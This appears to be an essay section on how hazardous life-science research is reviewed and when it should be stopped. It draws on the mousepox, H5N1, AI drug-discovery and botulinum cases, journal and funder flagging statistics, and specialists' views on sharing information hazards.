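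The advice to write a stopping rule before each step needs qualifying, because the executives who wrote their own rules gained little from them, and some ignored them. A team should therefore ask a reviewer to set the limit, or at least approve it, and someone outside the team should decide whether the result has crossed it. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend basing such rules on objective data, which leaves less room for optimistic interpretation. It also helps if the work stops automatically when the result crosses the limit, so that continuing requires a new decision.

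A rule can cover only the dangers that someone foresaw, so a new reviewer can help by responding to surprises. But even someone who had no part in starting the work may be too optimistic. In Schmidt's experiment, people who had taken over a less innovative product were the least likely to continue at the first review, yet about 60% of them did. Biyalogorsky and colleagues advise finding a person with no earlier beliefs about the project. That excludes anyone who helped write the funding proposal or has heard the investigator describe the project enthusiastically for a year. The new reviewer should see the results and the stopping rule first, then write down a decision before talking to the team.

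Some evidence from real organisations suggests that this helps. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied business loans at a bank and found that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker each made lenders less likely to increase their commitment to struggling borrowers. But some lenders avoided downgrading a borrower's risk rating when a downgrade would have led the bank to intervene, and then committed more to that borrower.

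Researchers could respond in the same way. If a "high" risk rating leads to a long review or a new person taking over, an investigator has a reason to write "intermediate" instead. The people who rate the danger should therefore not be those who would lose control of the project if the rating is high. Where only the investigator knows enough to give a first rating, random checks of low ratings help here too. A project whose rating has stayed for months just below the level that triggers extra review deserves a check in any case.

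Bringing in a new reviewer also makes accumulation and drift harder to notice, because a newcomer doesn't know what the team did in earlier steps or how cautious the first reviewers were. Each new person is also someone who could leak the findings. A reasonable compromise is to keep one reviewer throughout the project and add a new one at a few important points, such as before the first irreversible step. The continuing reviewer keeps the log and the original baseline. The newcomer reads both and decides whether the work should go on. If either reviewer says no, the team stops until someone outside the project has heard the reasons.

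## How past reviews have performed

Boulding and colleagues could compare remedies for failing products because every executive faced the same hypothetical decision. The evidence about hazardous research consists mainly of a few famous cases, counts of how many papers reviewers flagged, and the opinions of people in the field. None of it compares projects explored in steps with similar projects explored all at once.

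### What the public record leaves out

A controlled comparison would be hard to run because serious harm is rare. If 1% of projects done all at once led to serious harm and working in steps halved that, a trial would need about 4,700 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to let some teams continue without review. An easier test would give reviewers invented proposals, some with a known danger hidden in them, and count how many dangers they caught and how many safe proposals they stopped.

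Public cases can't supply those figures, since a review that stops dangerous work usually leaves nothing for outsiders to read. Suppose 100 projects are dangerous, reviews stop 80 of them, and half of the remaining 20 become public. Outsiders see ten failures and no successes. They would see the same ten failures if only 20 projects had been dangerous and the reviews had stopped none. The reviews' sensitivity is 80% in the first case and zero in the second. Lewis and colleagues repeat stories of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after an alarming result, which suggest that unreported successes exist. But nobody can count them, and some may have been false alarms.

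Past cases are better at showing where a check was missing. A single failure can reveal that a committee asked the wrong question or saw the work too late. It helps to ask when someone could first have changed the outcome and what they would have needed to know.

### Mousepox and the unlikely result

Around 2000, researchers in Australia, where plagues of mice destroy crops, were looking for a virus that would make mice infertile. They added a gene to mousepox, a virus that is usually fairly mild. The altered virus killed the mice instead, including some that were vaccinated. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed about three in ten of the people it infected, so the result suggested that someone might be able to make smallpox resist its vaccine too. The researchers published the result in February 2001.

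The deaths surprised the team. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the team had written in its proposal that the work might create a virus that suppressed the immune system and killed the mice, but described this as unlikely because earlier test mice had been genetically resistant to mousepox. The biosafety committee of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and a government committee on genetic research both reviewed the plan. Ron Jackson, one of the two lead researchers, recalls that neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment.

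Those approvals were the earliest point at which a review could have made a difference. The committees considered the experiment's risks to people and the environment, which were few because it used a mouse virus in a sealed laboratory. To see the larger danger, they needed to ask what the unlikely result would teach someone interested in smallpox. Evidence was available, since Jackson says four earlier papers had described a similar effect in a related animal virus. Lewis and colleagues report that another group at the same institution thought the outcome was predictable and the experiment was a mistake.

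The committees could have asked that question and still approved the project. The sentence about a lethal virus was almost a stopping rule. They only needed to add that if vaccinated mice died, the team would pause and call a named official before doing or writing anything more.

Without such a rule, the researchers had to improvise. They consulted colleagues and two eminent smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress the findings. *Killer virus*, New Scientist's report on the experiment, states that they also consulted the Department of Defence before submitting the paper, but Brown says in the podcast episode *Dual-Use Dilemmas and the Responsibility of Scientists* that the military never responded. The head of CSIRO also contacted the government, which had no objection because it found no breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. This was the wrong test, because the convention bans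 weapons, and a legitimate experiment can fully comply with it while producing very dangerous information.

Nobody seems to have planned for the press either. The other lead researcher, Ian Ramshaw, mentioned the forthcoming paper while New Scientist was interviewing him about something else. The magazine timed an article to coincide with the paper's publication, under a headline that put the world "one step away from the ultimate bioweapon". Jackson thought it sensationalised the work. The article also made far more people aware of the paper, and so of where to find any hazardous information it contained.

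Experts disagreed about whether publication was a mistake. Some thought the findings presented only a danger to society, while others thought the paper did a service by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough, which prompted work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues report both views without settling the question, but they argue that the case for disclosure needed to be very strong because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation. An earlier review might also have decided in favour of publication, but it would have considered the question before the result existed.

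### H5N1 flu and the finished manuscripts

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu began with two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed between them. Both teams showed that altered versions could spread through the air between ferrets. Tu, a nonproliferation researcher who described the dispute for NTI while it was going on, gives most of the dates in this table. The vote comes from the sociologist Brian Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*

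| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2011 | Fouchier describes his results at a conference in Malta |
| 20 December 2011 | The US advisory board announces its advice that the journals leave out key details of the methods |
| 20 January 2012 | Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers suspend such work for 60 days, a pause they later extend |
| February 2012 | A World Health Organization meeting favours publishing both papers in full |
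| 29 February 2012 | The US health department asks the board to meet again |
| 30 March 2012 | The board reverses itself and supports publication, by 12 votes to 6 for one of the papers |
| 20 April 2012 | The health department accepts the new advice |
| 2 May 2012 | Nature publishes Kawaoka's paper in full |

Lewis and colleagues summarise the December advice as a recommendation not to publish. Tu and Rappert describe it as a recommendation to publish without certain details, which is milder but harder to carry out.

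The board said it had changed its mind because new information made immediate misuse look less likely and the benefits to public health look greater. One member alleged that the National Institutes of Health, which manages the board, had chosen speakers who favoured publication. In a leaked letter, a member complained that the discussion had been more about "how to get us out of this difficult situation" than about weighing risks. A good review should reverse a decision when better evidence warrants it, but outsiders can't tell how much evidence swayed the board and how much pressure did. The new information did not persuade six of the 18 members, who still objected to one paper.

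By then there was also little left to protect, because many scientists outside the two laboratories already knew the methods and results. Richard Ebright, a biologist who wanted such research to end, called publication controls "utterly futile". Leaving out the details would have meant deciding who had a legitimate need for them, and Tu expected hundreds of scientists to qualify. The US Government had no system for this, because the board had never given such advice before. Tu asked whether such a system would have stopped Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI identified as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins had worked on anthrax in government laboratories for decades.

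The Dutch Government tried export controls instead. It told Fouchier he needed a licence to publish and could face up to six years in prison if he published without one. He first said he would ignore the requirement, then applied for a licence and got one.

A funder could have intervened years earlier, and would have needed to know far less than the mousepox committees did. The experiments were meant to produce the hazard, a virus that spread more easily between mammals. Anyone who read that aim could have asked whether a safer study would help public health as much, and who should see the results if the experiments succeeded.

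Suitable criteria had existed since 2003, when a National Academies report listed seven kinds of experiment that should have a security review before they began, including any that would make a pathogen more transmissible. The advisory board proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research in 2007, but Rappert writes that the board was still waiting for an official response in late 2011. During those four years, the government didn't require anyone to apply the transmissibility criterion, which would have flagged both projects. In 2013 the health department introduced a special review of this kind of H5N1 research before it could be funded.

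That change covered only one kind of research. When PLOS ONE published the synthesis of horsepox, another relative of smallpox, in 2018, critics again debated the work after it was finished. NTI's *Risky Business* welcomed the journal's wish to encourage discussion but expressed hope that future discussions would come before the research.

### Six hours without a decision

The drug-discovery demonstration left even less time for a review. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had agreed to give a conference talk about the misuse of their technology. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that the company's altered software was proposing deadly molecules in under six hours. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022)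 describes this as a thought experiment that turned into a computational proof. The team apparently had no outside assessment before it started computing, and it explored the whole question in a single step. Its main precautions, making none of the molecules and withholding the operational detail, limited what happened afterwards.

The first chance for a review came before anyone ran the software. A reviewer would have needed to know what the audience already believed and how much a finished run would add. If the experts at the conference accepted that someone could redirect such software, the speakers could simply have said so. If the experts doubted it, the team could have steered the software towards a harmless property, such as a bitter taste, and shown that this worked. Discussing these options for half an hour would have added about 8% to a six-hour job.

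The full demonstration did get attention. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team also published a commentary and briefed the White House science office. Filippa Lentzos, a co-author, thought the work could be a useful starting point for policy. A demonstration using a bitter-tasting molecule might not have led to that briefing.

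Others doubted that the team had found much of a danger. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". If he is right, the run did little harm, but the warning was also less useful. Either way, the team could judge how large the hazard was only after they had created it.

In *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons*, Hendrix lists the team's proposed remedies, including more ethical training for students and a code of conduct for industry. Training might have made someone hesitate, but a code could do more if it required a second person to approve any deliberate test of misuse before it starts.

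### Why reviewers flag so little

These cases are famous partly because reviewers have rarely flagged anything. Rappert collected figures from journals and funders.

| Reviewer and period | Work screened | Work flagged | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | Extra biosecurity review |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 biology manuscripts | 28 | None rejected for this reason |
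| Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, 2009 to early 2014 | Grant applications | 2 | Both refused on scientific merit |
| NIH, outside projects with dangerous pathogens or toxins, early 2012 | 381 projects | 10 | Classed as dual-use research of concern |
| NIH, its own projects of the same kind, early 2012 | 404 projects | 0 | No further step needed |

The microbiology journals flagged about one manuscript in 5,300, and the Nature group about one in 2,600. Rappert concluded that no formal civilian review since 2003 appeared to have found that the risks outweighed the benefits. Later figures look similar. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) records that the US advisory board had reviewed six manuscripts since 2004. Nature had sought technical assessments of six papers in 2015 and 2016, and rejected none over the risk.

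Reviewers may have flagged very little because there was little to find. The director of the NIH institute that distributed much of the American money for biodefence reportedly said that NIH had never looked back on a funded project and judged it improper, but this is weak evidence because the agency was judging its own decisions. Rappert also points out that the United States spent billions more on biodefence after 2001, much of it on the kind of work most likely to raise concern, and reviewers still flagged very little.

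The other obvious explanation is that few people knew what to look for. Many procedures rely on investigators to report their own work, and surveys have repeatedly found that few scientists think about misuse. Tim Stearns, a Stanford biologist, told the National Academies that few faculty in his own department were familiar with the advisory board. Imperiale doubted that journal editors and reviewers had the training to recognise research that could be misused. The label "dual use" may not have helped them. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) argue in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that it had failed to clearly identify which research needed more scrutiny.

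The NIH figures suggest that judgement varied too. None of the ten flagged projects was in NIH's own laboratories. If the ten had been spread at random among all 785 projects, the chance of that would be about 0.07%. Either the projects in NIH's laboratories were very different from the rest, or the people assessing the two groups judged very differently.

Some scientists also act before any formal review. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six respondents said worries about bioterrorism had led them to change what they studied, whom they worked with or what they told others. Only 16% of those asked completed the survey, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. But even if nobody else had made such changes, those who reported them would be over 2% of everyone asked. This figure isn't directly comparable with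 the journals' counts because it counts people rather than manuscripts, but it suggests that official counts miss a good deal of caution.

Rappert's most interesting explanation is that the reviews were set up in a way that made rejection unlikely. Reviewers usually took the benefits of research for granted but wanted evidence of the risks, and they had no agreed method for weighing the two. They also considered papers one at a time. When scientists reconstructed the 1918 flu virus in 2005, the final papers followed a long series of funded and published studies, so a reviewer could have questioned the programme much earlier. Rappert would rather ask which lines of research deserve funding, and would involve more people in answering. Critics reply that precaution on this scale could stigmatise much legitimate science.

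We can't tell from the counts alone which explanation is right. If one in 1,000 of the Nature group's manuscripts was hazardous, there were 74 hazardous manuscripts, and its reviewers, who raised 28 flags, caught at most 38% of them. If the true rate was one in 10,000, there were about seven, and the reviewers could have caught them all while raising about 21 false alarms.

There is good evidence for both low awareness and the assumption of benefit, so a low count of flagged papers is no reason to trust the reviews. A journal could learn more by asking independent specialists to reread a random sample of papers it hadn't flagged. If one in 1,000 of these papers was hazardous, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one. The specialists would have to keep their list of hazardous papers private, since it would identify the ones nobody had noticed.

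### When caution costs too much

Reviews can also fail by restricting something that turns out to be much less dangerous than people feared. In 2013 American researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, and concluded that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise it. They consulted several federal agencies, then persuaded a journal to publish their papers but withhold the genetic sequence until someone had developed an antitoxin. The next year, Rappert cited this as a prominent example of scientists restricting their own work.

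Lewis and colleagues report that the restriction left few laboratories able to work on a treatment. When the researchers later shared strains with other laboratories, those laboratories found that the toxin resembled known types more closely than the first papers had claimed, and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The agencies and the journal had reviewed what to publish, but the claim behind their decision still needed an independent test. Giving the sequence privately to one or two other laboratories at the start would have exposed it to very few people and might have corrected the mistake much sooner.

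People who work in biosecurity complain of similar problems every day. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, 11 experienced specialists explain how they handle information hazards. The organisation chose people it considered trustworthy, so their answers show a range of views but not how common each view is. Four argue mainly for more openness.

One of the four found it surprisingly hard even to define the problem when entering the field, because nobody would spell it out. Another says a few people have gained a great deal of influence by holding information that others can't see. This specialist likes most of them but has watched them reason about subjects where the facts are public, and thinks they make too many mistakes to deserve that much trust. Junior people are worse affected, because they can't set priorities without knowing what they are trying to prevent. They often defer to their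 seniors and repeat a short list of approved ideas, such as protective equipment.

Secrecy also excludes people who might notice an error. Suppose a threat assessment contains a serious mistake, and each expert who reads it has an independent 20% chance of spotting it. Three readers will find the mistake about 49% of the time, and fifteen will find it about 96% of the time. For a hazard that could kill millions, three readers may still be the right number, but the group should be much less confident in its conclusions than a group of fifteen could be.

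Governments face the same difficulty when advocates can't explain their reasons. At $500 each, powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion, not including storage and replacement. A finance ministry would want to know what threat could justify that spending, and it couldn't learn from a black-box description how likely the threat was. An official who hears only that the reasons are too dangerous to share may well suspect there are none.

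The most practical complaint concerns the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to one of the specialists, the US Government shares only some of the sequences it thinks may be dangerous, because of the information hazard. Screeners, who are among the people best placed to use this information for defence, may therefore miss a sequence that the government already suspects is dangerous.

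The more cautious specialists reply that openness can't be reversed and its harms fall on everyone. One fears that public concern could inspire attackers, and would disclose information publicly only when there is no other way to reach the people who need it. Another would not publicise the genetic sequences of new potential pandemic pathogens. An American expert report of 2004 favoured publishing the sequences of all pathogens, but this specialist thinks that advice is out of date now that DNA synthesis is more accessible. A third is irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining how to misuse it.

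Much of the disagreement is about who should receive the information. Several of the people who want more openness want it with colleagues, officials and the companies that screen DNA orders, while the more cautious people worry mostly about the public. One specialist suggests a test that both groups could use before sharing something: whether it is needed to inspire action, and whether the recipient has the power to act and can be discreet. The screening companies would pass if they could keep the sequences secure, but a newspaper would fail because it could not be discreet.

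The test is less useful for newcomers, who can't yet act on much. They still need to learn how their seniors reason, and old cases such as mousepox are a fairly safe way to teach this, because the arguments on both sides have been public for 25 years.
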